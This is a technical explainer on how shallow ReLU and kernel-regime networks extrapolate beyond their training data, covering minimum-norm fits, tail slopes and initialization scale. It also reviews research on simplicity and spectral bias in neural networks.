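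*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) tests extrapolation on soil consolidation, a process that slows down over time. Networks with two hidden layers of 32 units learned from the first two years of data and predicted up to year ten. All fitted the first two years to within about 2 to 3 mm. Beyond that, the ReLU network's prediction grew linearly and its typical error reached 104 mm, compared with 32 mm for tanh and sigmoid networks, which levelled off too early. Linear extrapolation therefore suited this process poorly, but the test gives little evidence of exactly where the linearity begins.

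### When the data lie far from the origin

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the training region always surrounded the origin or, for the square roots, touched it. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers training data far from the origin and a test point close to it. The test point is as far from the data as in those experiments, but the kernel-regime network is curved there.

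This can happen because the NTK is not *translation invariant*, meaning that shifting all training and test inputs by the same amount changes the predictions. (Rotating them all about the origin does not.) For example, when the only training example has value 1 at x = 0, the average kernel-regime network predicts 16.4 at x = 100. When the same example is at x = −100, the network predicts 0.0016 at x = 0, even though the test point is again 100 units to the right of the example.

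The second network's prediction bends sharply at the origin. It falls from 1 at x = −100 to almost 0 at x = 0 in a nearly straight line, then stays within 0.004 of zero up to x = 100. About 82 per cent of the change in slope happens between x = −1 and x = 1. The network bends there because its kinks cluster around the origin, and kinks bend the prediction whether or not there are data nearby. A prediction that leaves the data in a nearly straight line can therefore bend a hundred units away.

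Kim's theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime with any number of training examples. Kim keeps the test point near the origin and shifts all the training inputs a distance t in one direction, then lets t go to infinity. Seen from the origin, the examples all lie in practically the same direction, so every entry of the kernel matrix K(X, X) approaches the same number times t². A matrix whose entries are all equal has no inverse, so Kim adds a small regularising term to make it invertible.

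Kim then differentiates the network's output at the origin. The derivative of an on/off switch is zero except at the switching point, so the second derivative at the origin involves only the units whose kinks pass through it, which are those with zero bias. This second derivative is generally nonzero. Kim concludes that all higher derivatives are zero and that the network extrapolates quadratically near the origin.

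The last part is too strong. With a single example at a large negative x, the prediction near the origin is proportional to

1 − πx + 2x arctan x = 1 − πx + 2x² − (2/3)x⁴ + …

The curve's expansion around the origin has a quadratic term and no cubic term, but its fourth-order term is not zero. Kim's proof differentiates the coefficients of the features but leaves out the density of the random weights, which also varies with the bias and contributes to the fourth and higher derivatives. The curve is close to a parabola within a few tenths of the origin, but not at a distance of 1. Kim reports no experiments, and the calculation applies only to infinitely wide networks.

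Kim points out that this does not conflict with Theorem 1, which fixes the data and moves the test point outwards. The constant in the theorem's rate can be large, depending on the data. If the data are at −100, a ray that leaves them through the origin still becomes linear eventually, but a few units past the origin instead of at the edge of the data. Subtracting the mean from the inputs before training is a common step that puts the origin among the examples, so the densest cluster of kinks lies inside the data. It also changes the network's predictions everywhere else, including the slope of its tails.

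## What decides the slope outside the data?

The networks for y = x² described so far have different slopes outside the interval [−3, 3]. Beyond x = 3, the six-unit network has a slope of 5, the slope of the 64-unit GELU network settles at 5.50, and that of the average infinitely wide network, which had only three examples, settles at 3.04. Many networks can fit the examples, and the slope depends on which one training selects.

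The most exact results concern networks with small weights. Practitioners often train with *weight decay*, which adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. As the strength λ of this penalty shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest total loss approaches the *minimum-norm interpolant*, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all networks that fit the data exactly.

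### The price of a bend

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what this means for networks with one input and one row of units. They define the cost of a network as ½ Σᵢ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²), which leaves out the biases. The cost of a function f is the lowest cost of any network that computes it, however wide, or a limit of such costs if f has infinitely many bends. Their theorem is

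cost(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total variation of the slope, and the other term adds up the two tail slopes.

The integral comes from the penalty on each unit a · max(0, wx + b). Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the unit's output unchanged but changes its penalty, ½(a² + w²). The penalty is lowest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |a||w|, which is also the size of the slope change at the unit's kink. A network's total penalty is therefore at least the sum of the sizes of its slope changes.

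The other term depends on which way the units face. A right-facing unit (one with positive w) whose kink changes the slope by p adds p to the right tail slope and nothing to the left. A left-facing unit whose kink changes the slope by q adds −q to the left tail slope and nothing to the right. The two tail slopes therefore add up to Σp − Σq. The cost is at least Σ|p| + Σ|q|, so it is also at least |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|.

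A network can always attain the larger of the two bounds. It can split any bend between a right-facing and a left-facing unit with the same kink, in any proportion, without changing the cost. Varying the proportions gives Σp − Σq any value between minus and plus the total variation. If the tail slopes sum to more than the total variation in absolute value, the network needs extra pairs of units whose kinks cancel, and these raise the cost to exactly |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|.

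### The line through the last two examples

Finding a minimum-norm fit now amounts to finding a function through the points that minimises this maximum. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring examples with straight lines always gives one of the functions that do this, provided the two tail slopes are also chosen to minimise it.

For y = x² sampled at the whole numbers from −3 to 3, the lines joining neighbouring points have slopes −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. If the tails keep the outer slopes, the total variation of the slope is 10 and the tail slopes add up to 0, so the cost is 10. Any other tails have a higher cost. The function rises by 5 between x = 2 and x = 3, so its slope averages 5 there. A steeper tail would add to the total variation, and so would a flatter one, because the slope would have to reach at least 5 and then fall again.

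The right tail is therefore the line 5x − 6. At x = 6 it gives 24, where x² is 36, and at x = 30 it gives 144, as before, where x² is 900. The hand-written six-unit network computes the same function. Its slope changes add up to 10, so rescaling each unit's two weights to equal size makes it a minimum-norm network.

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, proves a general version for networks with a *free linear unit*, an extra term ax + b that the penalty leaves out. The penalty then depends only on the total variation of the slope. Every minimum-norm fit follows the line through the last two examples from the second-to-last example onwards, and the same holds on the left. No part of the fit is steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring examples.

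A minimum-norm fit has more freedom between the outer examples. Where the data curve the same way at neighbouring examples, spreading a bend out doesn't change the total variation. A minimum-norm fit to the parabola may therefore bend at many places between −2 and 2 instead of only at the examples. Savarese and colleagues saw this freedom in 2019 when they fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units, using λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost of 4.35 but learned visibly different functions.

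Only two examples determine each tail, so its slope is very sensitive to noise in them. Suppose the examples are 0.1 apart and each target contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope of the line through them then has a standard deviation of 1.4. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024) describes the same sensitivity in networks trained on the same data, where tiny differences at the edge of the data can send their straight tails in different directions. A larger λ reduces the effect, because the network no longer has to fit every error exactly.

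### When the cheapest fit to a straight line bends

Now take y = x at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. One would expect the simplest fit to be the line itself, but without a free linear unit it isn't the cheapest. The line has no bends, but its tail slopes add up to 2, so it costs 2. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) uses two units that cost 1 each. The single unit in

max(0, x + 2) − 2

fits all five examples at a cost of 1. This function stays flat at −2 everywhere to the left of the data and rises with slope 1 to the right.

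Its mirror image, which rises on the left and is flat on the right, has the same norm, as does any fit whose tail slopes lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. At x = 10, the minimum-norm fits therefore give anything from 2 to 10. The bend can also be far outside the data. For example, max(0, x + 1000) − 1000 follows the line as far as x = −1000, and it also has norm 1 because the norm doesn't count biases.

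The cost formula gives a general rule for the tail slopes. Suppose the examples are joined with straight lines. Let S be the absolute sum of the two outer slopes, and let V be the total variation of the slope. If S is at most V, the tails keep the outer slopes. This is the case for data that change direction, like the full parabola. If S is larger than V, the lowest-cost fits bring the sum of the tail slopes closer to zero by (S − V)/2. For example, the same parabola sampled only at x = 1, 2 and 3 has S = 8 and V = 2, so the sum of the tail slopes drops by 3, and the right tail can have any slope from 2 to 5.

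When the network includes an unpenalized linear unit, the line y = x has zero penalty and every other fit has a positive penalty, so the minimum-norm fit is the line. Hanin notes that such a unit is not standard and that he includes it to make the mathematics cleaner.

Penalising the biases changes the answer again. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a kink at position p with slope change Δ then adds √(1 + p²) · |Δ| to the penalty. The one-unit fit with its kink at −2 now has a penalty of √5, or about 2.24. The straight line, built from two units with kinks at 0, still has a penalty of 2, and no other fit has a lower one, so the line is the preferred fit. But this depends on where the data are. For y = x at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the single unit max(0, x) has a penalty of only 1, and it is flat below zero.

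The choice of penalty therefore matters even when the data lie on a perfect line. It can matter less for classification, where the network only has to give each example an output with the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Drabik and colleagues prove that adding an unpenalized linear unit doesn't change which functions have the smallest penalty if the labels switch at least three times as the input increases and the inputs' signs meet a mild condition.

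### Why gradient descent may not find the cheapest fit

Plain gradient descent has no penalty term, so it stops at any exact fit, including the six-unit network with the eleven-unit zigzag attached.

Units whose kinks lie outside the data cause most of the difficulty. Some output zero on every training example, so plain gradient descent never changes them. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that weight decay leaves the kink of such a unit in place but shrinks the product of the unit's weights in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the step size. For λ = 10⁻⁵ and a step size of 0.01, the bend takes about 23 million steps to shrink to 1 per cent of its original size.

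Other units are on at every example. The unit max(0, 4 − x), for instance, computes the line 4 − x throughout [−3, 3] and switches off at x = 4. Training adjusts its weights, but the data don't determine where it should switch off. Several such units can produce the same linear trend on the data in countless ways that give different outputs beyond it.

Weight decay can also leave training stuck. Drabik and colleagues study four examples at −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels. The smallest possible weight penalty is 6, but without an unpenalized linear unit, training can stall on plateaus where the penalty is 7 or 11. The functions on these plateaus have kinks further out than any optimal function does. Adding the unpenalized unit removes the plateaus.

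General proofs that gradient descent finds minimum-norm fits are therefore scarce. Hanin calls it plausible but not obvious that gradient descent with vanishing weight decay would find them, and leaves the question open. He also cites a 2020 result that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, favours these fits if one adds random noise to the targets.

For a single unit and badly chosen data, earlier work found no general rule for where gradient descent ends up. When the examples' input vectors are all at right angles, gradient descent finds the minimum-norm fit exactly. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) study random data between these extremes, with many more inputs than examples. They prove that networks of one or two units end up close to the minimum-norm fit but not at it. With n examples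 and d independent inputs of equal variance, the gap is of order √(n/d). This setting is nearly the opposite of fitting a curve with one input and many examples.

### Large and small starting weights

How far a kink moves depends largely on the starting weights. Xu and colleagues' 2026 analysis of weight decay includes the equation of motion for a single unit. If the unit has output weight a and the vector (w, b) has length r, the direction of (w, b), which sets the kink's position, turns at a rate proportional to a/r. Without weight decay, a² − r² stays constant during training. A unit that starts with a large output weight and small input weights can therefore move its kink quickly, while one that starts with a small output weight and large input weights barely moves it.

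Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, derived two kinds of fit from this balance. If the kinks stay where they are and only the output weights change, as in the kernel regime of the previous section, the fit bends a little at each of many kinks and is smooth. If the kinks move, they collect at examples where the error is large and opposite in sign to the errors at neighbouring examples, and the fit consists of a few straight pieces.

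For the kernel regime, Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, identify the smooth function. After one subtracts a suitable straight line from the targets, training adds to the untrained network the function g that makes up the remaining error at every example and minimises

∫ g″(x)² / ζ(x) dx.

The function ζ measures how much bending the untrained units provide at x, and it depends on the distribution of the starting weights. For suitable uniform distributions, ζ is constant over the data and g is the *natural cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that is straight beyond the last example. For normally distributed weights and biases with equal spreads, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so the penalty on bending at x = 3 is a hundred times that at the origin.

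Jin and Montúfar's bound for one input puts a network of width n within about 1/√n of this solution, but only over the range of the data. Their theorem for several inputs covers any bounded region, and for one input its solution reduces to the same natural spline, which makes it possible to compare behaviour outside the data. The table applies five rules to three examples of the parabola and to the five examples of the straight line.

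| How the fit is chosen | Right tail slope, y = x² at −3, 0, 3 | Prediction at x = 10, y = x at −2, …, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm, free linear unit | 3 | 10 |
| Minimum norm, no free linear unit | 3 | anything from 2 to 10 |
| Minimum norm, biases penalised, no free linear unit | 3 | 10 |
| Average kernel-regime network, normal starting weights | 3.04 | 8.2 |
| Natural cubic spline | 4.5 | 10 |

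The natural spline comes closest to the parabola's slope of 6 because it can still bend between 0 and 3. The kernel-regime network with normal starting weights does nearly all its bending around the origin, where the penalty on bending is small, so its tail slope is close to 3, the slope of the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 9).

When the starting weights are small, the kinks have time to move before the network fits anything. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, trained a network of 200 units on five examples at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with targets 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, scaling the same random starting weights by a different factor each time. With factors from 0.8 down to 0.2 the fit was more or less curved, and at 0.1 and below its pieces looked straight. During the first phase of training, the kinks moved and lined up while the loss hardly changed.

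Maennel and colleagues prove that, as the factor goes to zero, training on K examples can produce only finitely many functions, each with at most 2K + 1 kinks, however many units the network has. They also point out that this limit is too strict to describe practice. For example, if all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and all targets are positive, the units line up so completely that the network acts like a single unit and can't fit the data. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) reports similar behavior at intermediate scales, with kinks gathering near the examples and a fit close to straight lines between them.

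Small starting weights also reduce the effect of stray units on the tail. A unit that is off at every training example keeps its initial slope change of |a||w|, so dividing all starting weights by 10 divides that change by 100.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues extended these findings to large starting weights. They trained 200 units with weight decay on four examples from a target with two kinks. The network behaved like a kernel method at first and had fitted the data after about 450 passes through the examples. Its weights then shrank until about pass 16,000. By pass 80,000, the units had gathered into two groups and the function was close to the target. Stopping when the training loss was lowest would have given a different function.

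Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove that a very wide network trained with weight decay and a little random noise ends up with finitely many distinct units, whatever its starting weights. No two of these units have the same pattern of being on, off or exactly at the kink across the training examples. If the network has one input, at most one kink can therefore remain outside the data. A unit whose kink lies there is either off at every example, in which case weight decay removes its contribution, or on at every example, and only one unit can have the all-on pattern. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited training.

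*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can favour small-norm solutions without weight decay or infinite width. It studies a network without biases, with both layers trained on a linear target, one example at a time. With four or more units there are infinitely many exact solutions, and gradient descent started at any of them would stay there. But if the starting weights are small enough, every unit turns to point almost exactly along the target's direction or against it, as in the minimum-norm solutions. The relative sizes of the units at the end still depend on the starting weights. All the exact solutions compute the same linear function everywhere, so which one training reaches has no effect on extrapolation.

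Small starting weights are not always an advantage. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) argues that, with weight decay, the loss landscape is favourable only if the network is very wide and its starting weights are large.

### Local trend or random start?

In *ReLEx*, Lopedoto and Weyde (2020) reported that the tails of ReLU networks vary widely and depend more on the random starting weights than on the data. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 200 evenly spaced points from [−2, 2] and tested them out to −10 and 10. They compared the networks with the tangent, the straight line that continues the target's slope from the edge of the data. They then repeated the training with ReLEx, a set of four extra loss terms that pull the kinks towards the data, spread them out, turn the units outwards and balance their directions.

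| Target | Mean squared error against the tangent, ordinary training | With ReLEx |
|---|---|---|
| x | 18.41 | 0.02 |
| \|x\| | 6.32 | 0.01 |
| x²/5 | 14.63 | 0.07 |
| 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 4.55 | 0.11 |
| sin x | 41.71 | 1.82 |

A tail that starts at the right height at x = 2 but has a slope wrong by 1 has a mean squared error of 21.3 up to x = 10. The ordinary networks' slopes were therefore typically wrong by about 0.9 for the target y = x, whose true slope is 1. The bent minimum-norm fits don't explain errors this large, because their error would be between 5.3 and 10.7 with their kinks at the edge of the data. Inside the data, the ordinary networks fitted every target almost perfectly except the sine. Their error there was 12.65, far worse than predicting zero everywhere, so the sine result is weak evidence about extrapolation.

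Rocha and colleagues describe a ReLU network as extending the affine map of its outermost region indefinitely. That is true of any ReLU network, including those of Lopedoto and Weyde, but the zigzag shows that the outermost region can begin outside the data. The straightness tests in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* don't contradict ReLEx either, because R² measures whether a tail is straight, not whether its slope is right. But in small tests by Ziomek and colleagues in 2025, networks typically continued the trend at the edge, which is evidence against ReLEx.

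The scale of the starting weights can explain much of the difference. A network trained in the kernel regime keeps the part of its untrained function that a kernel fit to that function's values at the training examples can't reproduce. Outside the data, that part includes all of the untrained network's bends.

These bends can be large or negligible, depending on how the network is initialized. By default, the neural network library PyTorch draws the hidden weights and biases of a one-input network uniformly between −1 and 1, and the output weights of m units uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m. A quarter of the kinks then lie outside [−2, 2], but those beyond x = 2 together change the slope by a random amount with a standard deviation of only about 0.04, whatever the width. If all weights and biases instead come from a standard normal distribution without scaling, the standard deviation is 1.4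 for 100 units.

Lopedoto and Weyde don't report their starting weights or the number of units. Their errors are about the size one would expect from large, unscaled starting weights and are hard to explain with PyTorch's default starting weights. The success of ReLEx also suggests that badly placed kinks were the problem, since its loss terms act mainly on the positions and directions of the units.

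A tail is therefore likely to continue the local trend if the starting weights are small or properly scaled, or if weight decay has had long enough to remove stray units. For a minimum-norm fit, the last two examples usually set that trend, but in the kernel regime every example influences the tail, and so does the position of the origin.

### Several inputs

With more than one input there is no equivalent of the line through the last two examples. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) extends the cost formula to this case, again with a free linear unit. The cost uses the *Radon transform*, which replaces a function by its integrals over all lines in the plane, or over all flat sheets in higher dimensions. It roughly adds up how strongly the function bends across each of these lines or sheets, and with one input it reduces to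 ∫ |f″(x)| dx.

The cost of a function that is zero outside a bounded region can depend on the number of inputs. With one input, a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over a base of width 2 has a cost of 4. With two or more inputs, a piecewise linear bump that is zero outside a bounded region generally has infinite cost for a network with one hidden layer. Each unit's kink runs along an entire line or hyperplane, so a bend needed among the examples continues outside them unless other units cancel it. Smooth bumps can have a finite cost, and Ongie and colleagues give an example of a function with infinite cost for one hidden layer and a small cost for two.

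Ongie and colleagues also prove that no kernel gives the same penalty. Minimum-norm fits and kernel-regime fits therefore minimize different penalties with several inputs too.

For the kernel regime there is at least one explicit formula. If the untrained units' kinks face all directions equally and have evenly spread positions, Jin and Montúfar show that the fit, averaged over random starts, has the form Σⱼ cⱼ|x − xⱼ|³ + u · x + k. The coefficients satisfy Σcⱼ = 0 and Σcⱼxⱼ = 0. Expanding this for inputs far away in the direction of a unit vector v gives the tail slope

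u · v + (3/2) Σⱼ cⱼ (|xⱼ|² + (v · xⱼ)²).

For the three examples of the parabola, c is 1/12, −1/6 and 1/12, u is zero, and the formula gives the 4.5 in the table. With several inputs, the slope changes smoothly with the direction v. Every example contributes to the slope, and an example far from the origin contributes more than one near the origin with the same coefficient.

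## In what senses do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Weight decay steers training towards functions that small weights can express, which is one sense of "simple". *Simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to fit data with simple functions, usually refers to something else. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent. Substantial evidence supports four of them, which concern the frequencies in a function, the length of its shortest description, the order in which networks learn things during training, and the number and size of the function's kinks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from inputs within the range of the training data.

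### Slow waves before fast ones

Adding up sine and cosine waves can produce practically any function on an interval. A wave's *frequency* is the number of times it repeats across the interval, and a function counts as simple if low-frequency waves make up most of it. *Spectral bias* is the tendency of networks to fit a target function's low-frequency waves earlier in training than its high-frequency ones.

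Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced points from [0, 1]. The target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15, ..., 50. The network fit the lower-frequency waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so that the highest-frequency wave contributed a hundred times as much squared error as the lowest.

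They also nudged all the weights of a trained network in random directions, and the fast waves deteriorated much sooner than the slow ones. This suggests that fast waves need precisely adjusted weights, so they would be rare among random networks and appear late in training.

For very wide networks, the kernel explains the order of learning. If r is the list of errors on the training examples and K is the table of kernel values between pairs of those examples, the gradient step given earlier changes r to r − ηKr. If r is an eigenvector of K, meaning that K only rescales it (Kr = λr), each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, and a share of about exp(−ηλt) remains after t steps. Any other list of errors is a sum of eigenvectors, each of which shrinks at its own rate.

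For inputs spaced evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, and for a ReLU network the eigenvalue at frequency k falls roughly as 1/k². This is because the one-input kernel given earlier has a corner at x = x′, near which it falls off in proportion to |x − x′|, and the amplitudes of the waves that make up a function with a corner shrink as 1/k². *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) accordingly finds that the time to learn a wave grows as k², so a wave of frequency 50 should take about 100 times as many steps as one of frequency 5.

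A smooth activation function makes the delay much worse. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues fall exponentially with frequency for tanh and GELU units, so fast waves are prohibitively slow to learn in the kernel regime. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) measured a decay of k^−2.01 in a numerical example and adds that a wider network has the same exponent. (It calls this the predicted rate for smooth activations, but it is the rate that a ReLU's corner produces.)

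Networks do not always learn low frequencies first, even in the kernel regime. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that they first learn the patterns along which the training inputs vary most, which are usually low-frequency waves. But when a fixed first layer turns the inputs into waves with frequencies centred on some value μ, the network learns frequencies near μ before the low ones. Rahaman and colleagues had already found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a curve that winds through the input space, because a function that alternates quickly along such a curve can vary slowly across the surrounding space.

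Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that spectral bias also occurs in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the frequencies of the learned function overall, making it less smooth, but lower them near the examples of each class.

### Short descriptions

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No general method can compute it, so researchers estimate it with a compression method, usually Lempel–Ziv, which looks for repeated stretches.

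Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, asked which functions a network computes when its weights are random. Their main network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The researchers sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function came up.

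Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, and all the common ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. If every function were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly never have produced the same function twice. The rth most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. If this law holds for all the functions, the most common has a probability of about 1 per cent and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range of 39 orders of magnitude. The draws can measure only the first eight or so of those orders, so the rest is extrapolated.

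Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b are constants. The bound doesn't prove that a network is biased at all, but it limits what form a bias can take. It caps the probability of complex functions and guarantees nothing about simple ones, so a function with a short description can still be very rare.

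None of this shows that the bias is why networks predict well on new inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, point out that earlier work could not test this properly because it had no good way of changing the bias. They used tanh networks, where larger initial weights weaken the bias. Their networks had the same seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and they varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8.

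Simple functions are more likely overall only if the probability of each function falls faster with complexity than the number of functions grows. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), all levels of complexity are equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.7K), functions of complexity 100 are together 2²⁷, or about 134 million, times as likely as functions of complexity 10.

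Mingard and colleagues found that the levels of complexity were almost equally likely with a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was too small an advantage to keep random networks from nearly always computing complex ones.

They then trained both kinds of network to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors and usually learned functions more complex than the target, while those with the stronger bias most often learned simpler ones. Neither kind did well on very complex targets. The distribution of functions among random networks also accurately predicted which functions trained networks would learn, so in this small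 system the preference comes mostly from the architecture and the scale of the weights. For ReLU units, the bias barely changes with that scale.

The preferred rule also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest message that contains a rule and the corrections needed to recover the data. For example, suppose a crude rule takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of corrections per example, while a better rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.1. The crude rule gives the shorter message below 225 examples, and the better rule does above that. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

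### Simple classifiers early in training

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks during training with a linear classifier, which decides according to a weighted sum of the inputs. They wanted to know how much of the network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Their measure is based on *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the correct label, the part of the network's success that L accounts for is

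I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

The last term is the information F gives about Y once L is known. If it is zero, the linear classifier accounts for all the information F gives about Y.

One task was to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first matched the best linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the network's information about the labels. An artificial classifier that was just as accurate but made its mistakes at random accounted for only 31 per cent. So the network and the linear classifier largely got the same images right. The network kept this shared information even when training continued until it fitted every example.

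A similar experiment compared an 18-layer network with smaller convolutional ones. At the point in training when the 18-layer network was as accurate as a six-layer one, the six-layer network accounted for 72 per cent of the larger network's information about the labels, against 40 per cent for a random classifier of equal accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues caution that a network early in training may still have a complicated decision boundary, even though its predictions mostly agree with a linear classifier's. They leave open why networks learn simple classifiers first and how best to measure complexity.

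*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) defines a simple function as one that an architecture can express with few units. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this means a function with few kinks.

Suppose the best fit with a single unit is a · max(0, wx + b). A network with 100 units can compute the same function using 100 copies of that unit whose output weights add up to a. Each copy's gradient is proportional to the original unit's, which is zero at the best fit, so training stalls even though a better fit exists. Such a point is called a *saddle*, because the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A small difference between the copies eventually grows until the network behaves as if it had two distinct units, and the loss drops quickly to the next plateau. Zhang and colleagues show a ReLU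 network gaining kinks as it goes through these stages.

The theory applies only when the starting weights are close to a configuration that acts like a small network, as very small random weights usually are. With large random weights, the loss generally declines smoothly, without stages, as in the kernel regime. The mathematical analysis of the stages covers two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights, which excludes ReLUs. For ReLU networks, the evidence consists of simulations and the theory's results on saddles, which still apply.

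*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that proofs for two-layer nonlinear networks exist only for particular training data, and that nobody has established the full sequence of stages for deeper networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) analyse the start of this sequence in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. When a deep ReLU network with small weights escapes the saddle at zero along the best direction, one pattern dominates each of the deeper layers, and in layer ℓ it is at least ℓ^¼ times as strong as any other (a factor of 2 in layer 16).

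### Few kinks

Holmes proposed a geometric measure of simplicity based on a function's kinks. A function is simple on a small interval if it has few kinks, and on a large interval if its kinks lie close together, because it is then straight over almost all of the interval.

By this measure, the strength of the preference depends heavily on how the random weights are drawn. For the expected number of kinks between −1 and 1 to be 100, a network needs 200 units if its weights and biases are uniform on the same interval, but about 15,700 if its weights are drawn jointly from a ball. By contrast, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on how often each Boolean function came up.

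Counting kinks ignores their size. A function with a thousand kinks may be almost straight if each one changes the slope only slightly, and a single large kink can make a flat function steep. The total variation of the slope adds up the sizes of these changes. Weight decay keeps this total small when the network has a free linear unit.

### Preferences of untrained networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues found simple functions in networks that had never been trained, so gradient descent can't be the only source of the preference. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues tested which parts of the architecture produce it. They assigned random weights to many kinds of network and evaluated each on a regular grid of inputs between −1 and 1. They scored the resulting functions by average frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and Lempel–Ziv complexity.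 The three scores were closely correlated.

Almost every random ReLU network scored low, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units scored much higher as the weights grew or the network got deeper. A single unit shows why the size of the weights matters. Increasing w makes max(0, wx) steeper, but the function still has only one kink. Increasing w raises the frequency of sin(wx) and turns the gentle slope of tanh(wx) into a sudden step.

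| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | lower |
| Layer normalisation | lower, and almost independent of the size of the weights |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | lower, at any depth |
| Width | none |
| Multiplying two computed values | higher |
| Depth | higher, except in plain ReLU networks |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency, whose units are fixed sine waves with evenly spread frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless on new inputs. Neural networks therefore have no inherent preference for simplicity.

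The preference persists through training. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and decide whether the remainder after division by M falls in the lower half of its range. The smaller M is, the more often the answer alternates as the sum increases. A ReLU network learned the task with M = 10, but with M = 7 and M = 4 it failed on new examples, even though it could fit the training examples perfectly. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions when the inputs to the activation were scaled up, and they needed more scaling for smaller M.

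Networks that begin with high-frequency functions often learn high frequencies well, which could mean that the starting function carries over. To separate this effect from the architecture's, Teney and colleagues started a simplicity-biased network from weights that gave a complex function. Training still did not lead to a complex solution. They don't rule out a role for gradient descent, which can reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find, and they leave open how its influence combines with the architecture's.

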